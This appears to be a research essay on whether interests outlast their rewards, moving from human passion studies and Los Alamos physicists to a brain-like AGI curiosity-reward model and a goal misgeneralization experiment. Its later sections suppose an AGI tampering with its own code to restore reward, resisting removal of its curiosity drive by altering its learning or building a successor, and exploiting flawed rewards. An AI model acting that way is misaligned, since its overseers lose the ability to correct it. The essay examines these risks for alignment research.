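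Nobody seems to have followed a large group of people from their first curiosity about a subject to see how many still cared about it ten years later. We hear about the number theorist because her interest lasted. Most people can probably name several school subjects that briefly fascinated them and they haven't thought about since. New Year's resolutions offer a rough comparison. According to *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains*, many people give theirs up by mid-February, partly because they don't enjoy pursuing them. Fishbach and Woolley asked people in January how much they enjoyed pursuing their resolutions and how important the resolutions were. Enjoyment predicted who was still keeping them two months later, but importance did not. This suggests that people continue with things that reward them along the way.

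Interests also compete for time. Murayama lists selectivity as a distinctive feature of learning for its own sake, because nobody can be interested in everything, and a subject that gets a head start tends to pull further ahead. An intense interest can also hurt performance on other tasks. Bardach and Murayama describe a 2019 study by Jihae Shin and Adam Grant, in which employees who were extremely interested in one of their tasks did worse on average at the others. In a second study, people who had just worked on a fascinating task did worse at a dull task that followed, but not at an interesting one. This is a mild form of dominance. In more severe cases, some people feel compelled to pursue a subject even when it damages the rest of their lives.

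## Passion for research in scientists

Some scientists love their research but can set it aside, while others can't, even when their health or marriage is suffering. *Les Passions de l’Âme* (Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues, 2003) treats these as two kinds of passion for an activity one loves. A person with a harmonious passion decides when to do the activity, while a person with an obsessive passion feels unable to help doing it. Obsessive passion is the closest thing to dominance that psychologists have measured in large numbers of people.

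### Measuring passion

Vallerand and colleagues define a passion as a strong inclination toward an activity that a person likes, finds important and spends time and energy on. The activity also becomes part of her identity, so someone who does mathematics comes to think of herself as a mathematician. They believe the passion will be harmonious if she took up the activity freely, and obsessive if her self-esteem or other people's acceptance depends on the activity or if she can't control the excitement it gives her.

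Researchers measure harmonious and obsessive passion by asking people to think of an activity that is dear to them and rate 14 statements about it from 1 to 7. Seven statements concern harmonious passion, such as "This activity is in harmony with the other activities in my life." The other seven concern obsessive passion, such as "I have difficulty imagining my life without this activity" and "I have a tough time controlling my need to do this activity."

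Both kinds of passion differ from working hard for pay, since a person can work long hours for money at a job she dislikes. Curran, Hill and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of passion*, similarly distinguish passion from workaholism, because a workaholic need not like the work or see it as part of who she is. Addiction is harder to separate from obsessive passion. *Perceived role isolation and work addiction risk among entrepreneurs* defines work addiction by its symptoms, which resemble those of other addictions, and obsessive passion by how a valued activity became part of someone's identity. But one of the seven obsessive statements is "I am emotionally dependent on this activity," which an addict would also agree with.

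An obsessive passion also isn't necessarily a desire for the activity for its own sake. Curran and colleagues write that obsessively passionate people love the activity but also use it to prove their worth and win approval. A mathematician who needs to prove theorems to feel worthwhile might lose interest if something else made her feel that way. *Obsessive Passion* (Lalande, Vallerand and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a way of compensating for unsatisfied psychological needs. For example, a researcher with no friends outside the laboratory may cling to it because nobody respects her anywhere else. If so, a present reward sustains her obsession. Allport had trouble ruling out the same explanation for the banker who misses the sea.

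### Students, cyclists and gamblers

Vallerand and colleagues first gave their questionnaire to 539 college students, whose favorite activities included dance, hockey, skiing and reading. Fewer than 4% named work or study. The researchers calculated the correlation between each kind of passion and other answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, holding the other kind of passion constant. Obsessive passion had a correlation of 0.50 with conflict between the activity and the rest of life. The correlation for harmonious passion was 0.11, too small to be statistically reliable. Students with more obsessive passion also felt worse when something kept them from the activity (0.55), while harmonious passion was almost unrelated to how they felt (−0.04).

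On the questionnaire, the students scored higher on average for harmonious passion than for obsessive passion, but the two scores were positively correlated (0.46). It is therefore more accurate to describe people by how much of each passion they have than to sort them into two groups.

In a second study, Vallerand and colleagues followed 205 football players through a season. Players with more obsessive passion at the start reported more negative emotions in their lives by the end, even after the researchers controlled for how they had felt in August. They were also slightly more likely to say they intended to play again the next year, but this result did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

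The third study, which looked at what people did as well as how they described themselves, had 59 recreational cyclists in Quebec fill in the questionnaire in August. Six months later, when ice and snow make cycling there dangerous, the researchers asked whether they were still cycling. The 17 who still cycled had averaged 4.47 for obsessive passion in the summer, compared with 2.83 for the 42 who had stopped. The two groups had similar scores for harmonious passion and had cycled almost the same number of hours in August.

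Vallerand and colleagues interpret this as rigid persistence, meaning that the cyclists kept going when they should have stopped. But they didn't ask whether the winter cyclists had fallen, wanted to stop or had found safe routes. Winter also made cycling harder, but the cyclists could still get rewards such as exercise, excitement and a sense of achievement, perhaps a greater one than in July. The study is therefore some evidence about dominance, but not about whether people would still want to cycle if cycling stopped being rewarding.

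The fourth study compared 75 gamblers who had just asked the Montreal Casino to ban them because they couldn't control their gambling with 71 regular customers. The banned gamblers averaged 5.12 for obsessive passion and the regulars 2.93, with no reliable difference in harmonious passion. However, the banned gamblers were describing how they had felt before they decided to quit. Someone who has just asked to be banned is likely to remember his gambling as a compulsion, even if it didn't feel like one at the time.

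### Ninety-four studies

Curran and colleagues combined results from 94 studies of the two passions. The table gives some of the average correlations. The correlations in the last two columns control for the other kind of passion, which matters because many people have some of both.

| | Harmonious | Obsessive | Harmonious, holding obsessive constant | Obsessive, holding harmonious constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
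| Conflict with the rest of life | −0.16 | 0.32 | −0.24 | 0.37 |
| Dependence on the activity | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Doing it for enjoyment | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Doing it because of outside pressure or rewards | 0.18 | 0.33 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
| Hours per week | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Measured performance | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Obsessive passion correlates moderately (0.32) with conflict between an activity and the rest of a person's life. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in obsessive passion account for about 10% of the differences in conflict. The share for dependence is about 45%.

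The enjoyment row is the most informative. People with more obsessive passion enjoy the activity more, but only because they also tend to have more harmonious passion. Among people with the same amount of harmonious passion, those who are more obsessive don't enjoy the activity more, but they depend on it more and spend more hours on it. As with the rats that climbed a barrier to reach an electrified rod, the pull of an activity can increase without the activity becoming more pleasurable. Obsessive passion is also associated with outside pressure and rewards, which is further reason to doubt that obsessive people want the activity purely for its own sake.

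Some of these correlations are partly built into the questionnaire. A person who agrees that her activity is "in harmony" with the rest of her life will naturally report little conflict, and one who calls herself emotionally dependent on it will score high on dependence. Vallerand and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in their four studies and removed four statements that seemed to describe outcomes, including the one about emotional dependence. They got the same results, but they had kept the statement about harmony and several about losing control, so some overlap remained.

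The direction of causation is also unclear, because 1,282 of the 1,308 correlations that Curran and colleagues analyzed came from data collected at a single time. Obsessive passion may damage a scientist's marriage, but a failing marriage may also lead a scientist to spend more evenings in the laboratory.

### Pushing other goals out of mind

An activity can override a person's other goals because she weighs them all and decides the activity matters most, or because she stops thinking about the others. Suppose an evening of number theory at home is worth 0.9 to a mathematician, and dinner out with her brother is normally worth 0.6. If she weighs the two, she will normally stay home, but she will go to dinner when her brother is in trouble and seeing him is worth 1.2. If she never thinks of her brother while she is working, she will stay home even when he is in trouble.

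Belanger, Lafreniere and colleagues (2013), in *When Passion Makes the Heart Grow Colder*, connect obsessive passion with the second possibility. They claim that obsessively passionate people suppress goals that compete with the activity, while harmoniously passionate people don't need to, because their other goals don't threaten it. This would explain how someone can neglect her children for years without deciding that they matter less than her work.

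The two possibilities call for different remedies. If the mathematician has pushed her brother out of mind, a phone call from him may change her plans, just as the students who were earning jokes earned far fewer after being asked how many they wanted. A reminder won't help if she has already thought about her brother and still prefers the theorem. An experimenter could help tell the two possibilities apart by reminding obsessively passionate people of a neglected goal and seeing what they do over the following weeks. A correlation between obsessive passion and conflict can't distinguish between them.

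### Surveys of academics

Psychologists have mostly studied passion in athletes, students, musicians and ordinary employees. Few studies look at academics, and some of those are about passion for teaching. In a 2008 study, teachers with more harmonious passion became more satisfied with their work and less burned out over time, while obsessive passion made no significant difference. In a 2023 study, harmonious passion for an academic career was associated with flexible persistence, and obsessive passion with rigid persistence. Researchers have also surveyed doctoral students, mainly to find out whether passion keeps them engaged and well.

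*Pros and Cons of Work Passion* (Ghislieri, Sanseverino and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of academics in this report, covering 1,119 people at 11 Italian universities during the COVID-19 lockdown. Academics with more obsessive passion for their work reported more conflict between work and family and more insomnia, while those with more harmonious passion reported less of both. The same pattern appears among students and athletes.

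But the survey was about work as a whole, and academics also teach, manage budgets and sit on committees. A professor who can't stop working may be obsessed with her research or afraid of falling behind. Ghislieri and colleagues write that people at universities can see a colleague's wish for a life outside work as a betrayal of the devotion they expect. The lockdown must also have caused a good deal of conflict and insomnia by itself. Molino, Zito and colleagues (2022), a team that includes most of the same researchers, acknowledge in *Dream or Dreamless Job?* that a single survey based on people's own reports can't establish causes.

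Retirement would be a better test of whether a passion for research outlasts its rewards. Mid-career surveys can't show this, because scientists still have nearly all the rewards. A retired chemist no longer needs promotions or grants, although she may still enjoy discoveries and her colleagues' respect. Psychologists could measure her reasons for working before she retires, then see whether she keeps doing research without a laboratory to run or plans to publish.

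### Pasteur, Darwin and Roe's scientists

Allport thought the French chemist Louis Pasteur was a clear case of a means becoming an end. He wrote that Pasteur forgot about his health, food, sleep and family for long periods, so none of these could be the root of his devotion to research. Allport gave no source for this description, and even if it is accurate, it rules out only a few possible motives. Pasteur was also famous, received money from the state and had a bitter rivalry with the German bacteriologist Robert Koch. Much of his research had practical aims, such as protecting silkworms from disease and people from rabies, and those aims remained. Allport never identified an original end that Pasteur no longer pursued.

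Charles Darwin's autobiography, which he wrote for his family in 1876, is better evidence because Darwin was describing himself. He greatly enjoyed Shakespeare as a schoolboy and loved poetry until he was about thirty. By his sixties he couldn't bear to read a line of verse, and he found Shakespeare so dull that it nauseated him. He had also nearly lost his taste for pictures and music. He wrote that his mind seemed to have become "a kind of machine for grinding general laws" out of facts.

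Darwin regretted no longer enjoying poetry and did not say that he had given it up to make time for science, so this may not be a case of one interest crowding out others, although it looks like one. He suspected that part of his brain had wasted away from lack of use, and thought that a little poetry and music every week might have prevented it. Old age and decades of illness may also have contributed. The loss was far from complete, since he still loved novels and was devoted to his family.

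Darwin also began doing science for its own sake. At Cambridge, where he was supposed to be preparing for the church, he collected beetles because he enjoyed it. He enjoyed his work for the rest of his life, and wrote that its excitement made him forget his daily discomfort. He also admitted that his love of science owed a lot to his ambition to win the respect of other naturalists. His interest lasted, but he was still getting at least three rewards from it: pleasure, relief from illness and reputation.

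The psychologist Anne Roe studied living scientists more systematically. For *The Making of a Scientist* (1953), she interviewed and tested 64 eminent American biologists, physicists and social scientists, all men, whom other experts had helped her choose. The trait they most clearly shared was absorption in their work. They worked long hours for years, often at night and on weekends, because there was nothing they would rather do. Many remembered a moment as students when they discovered that they could find things out for themselves, and after that they never wanted another career.

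Those memories fit the account that interest grows through rewarding discoveries. A student doing his first research project presumably wanted a grade or a degree, which an eminent professor no longer needs. But by then research had become his job and the source of his reputation. Roe also selected only successful scientists, so her sample excluded any students who were just as excited by their first project but later lost interest. The scientists she chose may also remember their early careers as more purposeful than they were.

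### Staying at Los Alamos

During the Second World War, the physicists Richard Feynman and Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Both said they joined because Germany might build one first. Their case is rare because we know both the original end and when it disappeared.

Richard Feynman kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and about ten weeks later he watched its first test. In a BBC interview broadcast in 1981, he said that his mistake was forgetting why he had started, and that it did not occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He explained that once people have decided to do a project like that, they keep trying to make it succeed.

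Rotblat had already left for Britain by the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking other scientists why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried that leaving would harm their careers.

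The contrast shows that a person who loses the original end may either stop or carry on. For Rotblat the work was still a means, and he stopped when it no longer served its purpose. Feynman's explanation sounds more like the urge to finish an interrupted task than a love of bombs. It also resembles the experiments in which people kept earning chocolates they would not eat, because they weren't thinking about what the chocolates were for. Both men were looking back decades later, however, when they knew what had happened at Hiroshima and had strong views about it.

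The scientists who stayed out of curiosity are especially relevant to a machine with a curiosity reward. Their work had begun as a way to stop Hitler, and curiosity was enough to keep them working after that purpose was gone. They were willing to help build a terrible weapon to see whether it would work. But the weapon had not yet been tested, so they were still curious about the result. Their case is evidence that people can keep working on a dangerous project while they are curious about it, but not that the project would still attract them once their curiosity was gone.

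Neither man's interest in physics depended on the bomb. Rotblat went back to research in Liverpool and later worked on the medical uses of radiation. Feynman left Los Alamos that autumn to teach at Cornell University, where for a time he lost interest in research. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalled that physics had begun to disgust him a little, although he used to enjoy it. He decided to play with it again without worrying whether the results were important. Soon afterwards he saw someone throw a plate in the cafeteria and worked out the mathematics of its wobble for fun. His enthusiasm came back, and the calculations led to the work that later won him a Nobel Prize. Even Feynman's years of devotion to physics did not keep him interested when he stopped enjoying it.

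## How a curiosity reward would attach to learned concepts in a brain-like AGI

Programmers could set a brain-like AGI's curiosity reward to zero, deliberately doing to it what happened to Feynman at Cornell. Whether the AGI would then lose interest in number theory depends on how it came to value number theory and where it stored that value. Steven Byrnes has described this process in enough detail to work through an example.

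### From a reward to a valued concept

Byrnes explains the process using his first bite of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. If asked beforehand, he would have said it would taste good, but he had no strong gut feeling about it. When the taste reaches his brainstem, innate circuits respond with a large reward. His Thought Assessors had predicted a small one, so they adjust to predict a large reward whenever he thinks of eating prinsesstårta. Although the brainstem still has no concept of cake, a concept in the learned part of his brain now has a value, and a plan to order the cake seems appealing.

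Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. He proposes that, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. If an AGI is thinking about prime numbers when it notices a pattern and gets a curiosity reward, the credit goes to the concept "prime numbers."

Curiosity differs from taste because no sense organ detects understanding. The reward function has to measure something about the machine's own thinking, such as how much its predictions have improved. The machine can therefore earn the reward without doing anything in the outside world. Byrnes worries that an AGI with no other drive might spend eternity running Rule 110, a very simple program that generates intricate patterns, in its head. Or it might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people. He suspects designers would also have to build in a tendency to pay attention to things like human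 activity and language, much as newborn babies seem drawn to faces. Without that, the subjects an AGI came to value would depend mostly on what it happened to be thinking about when it made discoveries.

Curiosity reward can be credited only to concepts the AGI already has, and at the start of training it has none. Nearly everything is new to it then, so it probably earns a lot of curiosity reward while its concepts are still crude. Many of the concepts credited early would be of simple regularities, such as how shapes move when a camera turns, which would soon stop producing curiosity reward.

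### Which concept gets the credit?

Suppose Byrnes is walking down the street, thinking about last night's TV show, when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain linked the pain to the show, he would expect back pain whenever he remembered it. He thinks brains mostly avoid this mistake because attention moves to the pain before the learning happens. Sometimes, though, the brain has to link a feeling to something that happened much earlier. Nausea puts people off whatever they tasted a few hours before, apparently because the neurons that respond to taste stay in a special state for hours. The designers of an AGI would have to choose how far back a curiosity reward reaches. If the time window was very short, the reward for an hour's work on a proof might attach only to the last line.

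Even a well-timed reward doesn't determine which concept the AGI comes to value, because several concepts are usually active at once. As Byrnes points out in *The technical alignment problem*, many different value functions fit the same history of rewards and differ only in new situations. An AGI that got its curiosity reward from studying primes might value prime numbers, understanding things in general, or the reward signal itself. Nobody could tell which while it was still working on primes. Once the curiosity reward was turned off, an AGI that valued understanding might be just as happy to study cancer, while one that valued the reward signal would have a motive to break into its own code and turn the reward back on.

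Byrnes thinks the first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep the credit. Suppose "prime numbers" has reached a value of 0.99, and each session on primes still brings a reward of 1. The AGI then forms a new concept, "making progress," which is active in the same sessions. If the AGI predicts reward by adding the values of active concepts, it already expects 0.99, so the prediction error is only 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.2, "making progress" gains 0.002, even though it better describes what the programmers chose to reward. Psychologists call this blocking. An animal that already expects food because of one cue learns little about a second cue that appears alongside it.

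"Prime numbers" keeps this advantage only while it predicts the reward as well as the newer concept, "making progress," does. When the AGI makes progress in chemistry, it isn't thinking about primes, so the error is close to 1 and "making progress" gains about 0.2. A dull session on primes lowers the value of "prime numbers." Byrnes added in January 2026 that a better predictor does replace the old one. An AGI that studied many subjects might therefore come to value progress in general, while one that trained only on mathematics would be more likely to value mathematics.

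### Judging plans by present values

In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes describes the value of a concept as a learned rule of thumb. The more a plan involves something the person likes, the better the plan seems. He suggests that the values of the parts of a thought roughly add up, but admits this is too simple. For example, someone who dislikes a politician will enjoy the thought of that politician losing, so "the politician losing" must have a value of its own.

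Suppose an AGI is comparing two ways to search for a cancer drug. Running simulations scores 0.80 on medical merit. An algebraic method scores only 0.75, but it involves number theory, which adds 0.10 because of past curiosity rewards, so the AGI chooses the algebra. It would still run the simulations if their medical lead were greater than 0.10, so number theory doesn't dominate its choices. But patients get a slightly worse search, and such a small bias would be much harder to notice than an obsession.

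In Byrnes's model, the AGI chooses plans by the value its Thought Assessors have learned to assign them, not by forecasting how much reward it will get. Byrnes knows from neuroscience that cocaine would give him intense feelings, but he has never taken it, and the idea of taking it hardly appeals to him. His Thought Assessors learn from experience and not from reading papers, which is why people become addicted after using cocaine but not after reading about it. In the same way, an AGI could know that its curiosity reward was off, correctly predict that number theory would bring no reward, and still choose it.

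The planning agent in the token example stopped wanting tokens as soon as it learned that the machine was empty. Byrnes's AGI would likewise stop studying number theory if it were doing so only to break a code and the code's owner switched to a different system. But if it had come to value number theory itself, learning that the reward was gone wouldn't be enough to make it stop valuing it. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, attributes this to separate learning processes for beliefs and desires. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda updates her beliefs without changing her desires, but she acquires a new desire when she tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant.

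A commenter on the essay thought that people can also reason their way to new desires. The commenter argued that very few people had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century, but that some now feel them viscerally because they have thought about the ideas for so long. An AGI that could do this might argue itself out of a fascination with primes, but it would first need some reason to want to.

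De Font Reaulx proposed in a 2026 talk that a reward is evidence about what is valuable, and that the value itself is what a mind tries to achieve. If so, an AGI's interests might be more persistent. An AGI that knew its programmers had disabled the curiosity reward might decide that the missing rewards were not evidence about the worth of number theory, just as someone who knows her thermometer is broken doesn't conclude from a reading of zero that the room is freezing. In Byrnes's model, by contrast, the value the AGI assigns to number theory falls automatically with each unrewarded experience, whatever the AGI believes about the cause.

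### A section that Byrnes deleted

Byrnes used to make a claim much like functional autonomy. He wrote that the brain's algorithms have no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end, because a thought that seems good has the same effect either way. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while, reaching for the phone came to seem good in itself, and he began doing it without knowing why.

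In January 2026 he deleted the section, saying he now thought everything in it was "wrong, or confused, or redundant." He didn't say which parts were which, so we can't cite the section as his current view or assume that he now believes the opposite.

Byrnes no longer vouches for the claim that a brain treats means and ends alike, but most of the argument about curiosity doesn't depend on it. In *The technical alignment problem*, which he revised the same month, he still supports attachment, writing that things that lead to desirable consequences tend to become desirable themselves. He also still distinguishes means from ends, contrasting a person who wants to stay alive because life is wonderful with a sick and exhausted novelist who wants to stay alive only until the novel is finished.

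That claim would have been weak evidence about persistence anyway, because Twitter was presumably still rewarding Byrnes while he had the habit of reaching for his phone. Under an ordinary learning rule, the habit would have faded if Twitter had shut down.

### A puzzle and an endless subject

We can use the learning rule from the token example to estimate how strong an attachment to a subject might become. Suppose the learning rate is again 0.2 and no further reward follows a visit, so each visit moves the stored value a fifth of the way toward the reward. The AGI spends time on a puzzle and on a subject that never runs out of new problems. The puzzle brings a curiosity reward of 1 on the first visit, which shrinks by a fifth on each later visit because there is less left to learn. The endless subject brings a reward of 1 on every visit. It resembles the unfinished interests that Allport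 thought could last a lifetime.

| Visits | Latest reward from the puzzle | Value of the puzzle | Value of the endless subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The puzzle's value peaks at about 0.41 after four or five visits. It never gets close to 1, because the reward shrinks while the value is still rising. After ten visits, its value is still 0.27, but the next visit will bring a reward of only 0.11. The AGI therefore overrates a dull puzzle for a while, though the overestimate corrects itself without help from the programmers.

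Many of the attachments that curiosity creates therefore fade, and the ones that remain are to subjects that keep providing something new. The example understates the difference, because a real agent would choose how to spend its time, and would visit the puzzle less and less often and the endless subject more. But no real subject is likely to be equally rewarding on every visit.

### Switching the reward off

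If the programmers set the curiosity reward to zero after twenty visits and let the AGI go on learning, the endless subject's value falls from 0.99 to 0.79 after one more visit, to about 0.11 after ten and to about 0.01 after twenty. The AGI therefore becomes attached to the subject, but the attachment doesn't persist once the reward stops.

This calculation assumes that the AGI keeps returning to number theory. Suppose its best alternative is worth 0.5. After four unrewarded visits, number theory is worth only 0.40, so the AGI switches to the alternative. The value of number theory then stays at 0.40, because there are no more unrewarded visits to lower it. Any plan that involves number theory still looks a little better to the AGI as a result.

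The calculation also assumes that the reward function returns a zero on each visit. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem often has no information of its own about whether a thought is good, so it uses the Thought Assessors' guess. A guess that confirms itself produces no error and never changes. Byrnes uses this idea to explain why a phobia of spiders, in which the mere thought of one causes a strong reaction, may survive thousands of harmless garden spiders and may take carefully planned exposure therapy to remove. If programmers removed the curiosity code and the AGI then relied on its own predictions about number theory, the value could stay at 0.99. Byrnes applies the idea to bodily reactions such as arousal and doesn't discuss it as a problem for curiosity. Programmers could probably avoid the problem by keeping the curiosity signal and fixing it at zero.

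They could also stop the AGI's desires from changing while letting it continue to learn facts. The subject would then keep its value of 0.99 no matter how many unrewarded visits followed. This is the clearest way for curiosity goal drift to happen, because the value outlasts the reward.

### A separate value function for each drive

Byrnes suggests a design that would make fading unnecessary. As in the *Reward Bases* proposal about the brain, the AGI would have a separate value function for each innate drive. Humans would write the formula that combines them, perhaps as a weighted sum. If the curiosity function gives number theory a value of 0.99 and the programmers change curiosity's weight from 1 to 0, that 0.99 stops counting immediately. This would change the AGI's long-term plans as well as its next action. Byrnes compares this to a steering wheel, which should turn the car as soon as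 the driver turns it.

This design would also let programmers see which drive makes a plan attractive, even if they can't understand the plan. An AGI might like some way of thinking because it helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with debugging code, and so on through ten more steps. Programmers could still tell from the separate value functions whether curiosity was responsible. Without them, people would have to examine the AGI's concepts directly. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes doubts that they could keep up, because there would be millions of constantly changing concepts, and a company that kept pausing its AGI to inspect them might lose to a more careless competitor.

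Setting the weight to zero stops the value of 0.99 from having any effect but leaves it in the curiosity function. If the programmers or the AGI restored the weight, the fascination would return at once, much as most of the rats' attraction to the electrified rod returned when the laser was turned back on. Deleting the curiosity function would be safer.

Brains seem to have this ability only over short distances. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares two experiments that appear to contradict each other. In one, by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, a small stick came out of the wall for eight seconds, and then a device sprayed disgustingly salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dislike the stick, and one of them stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected chemicals that made the rats crave salt for the first time.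 When the stick next appeared, the rats ran to it and gnawed it.

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They later tested the rats when they were thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain.

Byrnes explains the difference mainly by delay. The salt water came immediately after the stick, while rats that pressed the lever still had to walk over to their drink. He thinks the brain makes many specific predictions, such as "salt is coming," but that these fade within a few seconds or steps. Longer plans depend mostly on a single general estimate of how good things are, which combines all the drives. Dickinson once threw up after eating watermelon and drinking too much wine in Sicily. He woke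 up thirsty the next morning and went looking for watermelon. He felt sick only when he got close enough to see it.

If this is right, turning down someone's curiosity might make the page in front of her less appealing without changing her plan to spend her retirement on number theory. An AGI that copied the brain closely would have the same limitation. Designers could avoid it by giving each drive its own value function with a long time horizon, but they would have to do so from the start. Once a single function has learned the combined value of number theory, there's no simple way to tell how much of that value came from curiosity.

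### When other drives reward the same subject

Suppose the AGI also has a drive to please its supervisor, who praises its work on number theory. Each visit to the subject earns a reward of 1 from curiosity and 0.3 from praise, so the AGI learns to value number theory at about 1.3. If the programmers turn curiosity off, the value in a single value function falls gradually toward 0.3, reaching about 0.41 after ten visits. With separate value functions, it drops to 0.3 at once. In both cases, the AGI stays somewhat interested in number theory, but like the banker who sails for company, it is now motivated by a replacement reward, in this case praise.

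With a single value function, turning off curiosity could also make the AGI dislike something its designers wanted it to like. Suppose curiosity has already made the concept "number theory" worth 1 when the praise begins, and the praise adds 0.3. If "number theory" and "pleasing my supervisor" share the credit equally, their values become 1.15 and 0.15. When the programmers turn curiosity off, the total has to fall by 1. The two concepts split that loss equally too, which leaves number theory at 0.65 and pleasing the supervisor at −0.35. The AGI would dislike pleasing its supervisor only because that concept was active when the curiosity rewards disappeared.

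The AGI could undo this by pleasing its supervisor in other ways, since those experiences would show which concept deserved the credit. Separate value functions would prevent the problem, because the loss of curiosity reward would affect only the curiosity function.

### When to switch it off

Byrnes thinks programmers could turn off the curiosity drive of an intelligent AGI without making it less capable. One commenter objected that an AI without curiosity would miss important details. It might fail to notice a fire hose, for example, while trying to save someone from a fire. Byrnes replied that this was like claiming that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, has no such drive, but it learned from winning and losing that losing the queen is usually bad. Similarly, an AGI that wanted to save people from fires could learn that looking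 around helps.

This answers the objection well and also shows what healthy curiosity would look like, since AlphaZero can give up its queen when that helps it win. But AlphaZero never had a drive to protect its queen, whereas the AGI would have spent its early training with a drive for curiosity. A closer comparison would be a chess program that had earned points for keeping its queen until its programmers removed that reward. It would overprotect its queen at first and improve only after losing enough games that way.

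The timing also affects which attachments the programmers must deal with. If they turn curiosity off after five visits, the puzzle is worth 0.41 and the endless subject 0.67. After twenty visits, the puzzle is worth 0.06 and the endless subject 0.99. Stopping early would tend to leave the AGI with many mild interests, and stopping late with a few strong ones. The strong ones seem more dangerous because they are more likely to outweigh the goals its designers gave it.

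There is also a reason to turn off the curiosity drive before the AGI understands too much. An AGI that knows enough to do without the drive may also realize that it is about to lose its interest in number theory, and that less number theory will get done as a result. Byrnes compares this AGI to a man leading a campaign for nuclear disarmament who turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The AGI might avoid experiences that would change its desires, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so he won't become addicted. It might also change its own learning rate or build a successor that shares its interests.

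Programmers would therefore need to act after the AGI can do without curiosity and before it can stop them. Nobody knows whether there is any time between those points, although researchers can study parts of the problem in much simpler existing agents. Byrnes doesn't think resistance is certain. People often welcome changes in their desires as they get older. An AGI that cared more about helping its programmers than about primes would have good reason to let them turn off the curiosity drive.

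### Fitting desires to reward too little or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes training as gradually shaping an AGI's desires to match its reward function. The match can become too close, because every reward function that people know how to write has flaws. If an AGI gets reward for positive feedback from humans, it may learn that kidnapping their families is a good way to get it. Programmers could try to prevent this by freezing the AGI's desires before it learns to exploit such flaws. But if they do this too soon, the AGI will keep desires that the reward function would have corrected.

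Turning off curiosity makes this choice harder. A value of 0.99 for number theory matched the old reward function almost perfectly, but the new one gives no reward for number theory. Further training would remove the fascination but give the AGI more time to learn how to exploit its remaining rewards. Stopping its desires from changing would protect against that exploitation but preserve the fascination.

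The programmers could turn curiosity off, wait for the old values to fade, and only then stop the AGI's desires from changing. For this to work, the AGI would have to keep returning to its old interests without being rewarded. Its other desires would also go on changing in the meantime.

Byrnes rejects the simplest plan, which is to stop all changes to desires after a fixed amount of training. Stopping early can help in ordinary statistics because a program often learns the real pattern before the random noise. But he sees no reason to expect an AGI to learn the intended desires first. It might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people," because people get annoyed when they catch it. Similarly, the curiosity drive is active from the beginning of training, so an AGI might well become attached to prime numbers before it has any idea what a human being is.

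He has more hope for stopping only some changes, which he thinks may be how human compassion works. In his account, people learn to recognize another person's suffering when someone is physically present, and this learning pauses when nobody is there. That would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat their absent friends, even when they could get away with it. Designers could do the opposite with curiosity, letting the values it created fade while protecting the rest. This would be much easier with a separate value function for each drive.

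Another option is to edit the values directly. Byrnes once proposed finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AGI, giving it a very high value and preventing that value from ever fading. The same method could presumably set the value of "number theory" to zero. He has become more pessimistic about the proposal since 2023, partly because the meaning of a concept changes as the AGI learns more. A person judging whether a strange new technology would be good for human flourishing can consult her own feelings about it, but an AGI without those feelings would have to rely on whatever it had learned to associate with the phrase.

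Byrnes thinks this is a bigger problem than the other difficulty he raises, that the desires an AGI ends up with may depend on accidents of its training. Two machines with the same reward function might develop different fascinations because they encountered subjects in a different order. Mathematical fascinations might also be unusually stable. New discoveries could make it very unclear what counts as human flourishing, but they won't change which numbers are prime. If programmers fixed how much the AGI valued each concept, it might eventually find it easier to pursue its unintended interest in primes than to pursue human flourishing.

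## Experiments with artificial agents

An AGI fascinated by primes is hypothetical, but researchers have used reward to train much simpler agents, and some ended up pursuing things that had been useful only as a means to reward. Such agents are in some ways easier to study than people, because the experimenter knows exactly what earned the agent its rewards, can change the rewards, and can repeat the whole training with a new agent.

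### Keys and chests

An agent that collects too many keys is the closest machine parallel to a person who comes to love money. Matthew Barnett suggested the experiment. Koch, Langosco and colleagues ran it and reported it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which they expanded into *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent moves around a maze with keys and locked chests, and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent gets reward only for opening chests.

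Koch and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on randomly generated mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Every key could open a chest, so it made sense to pick up all of them. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent still made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, while a chest stayed shut.

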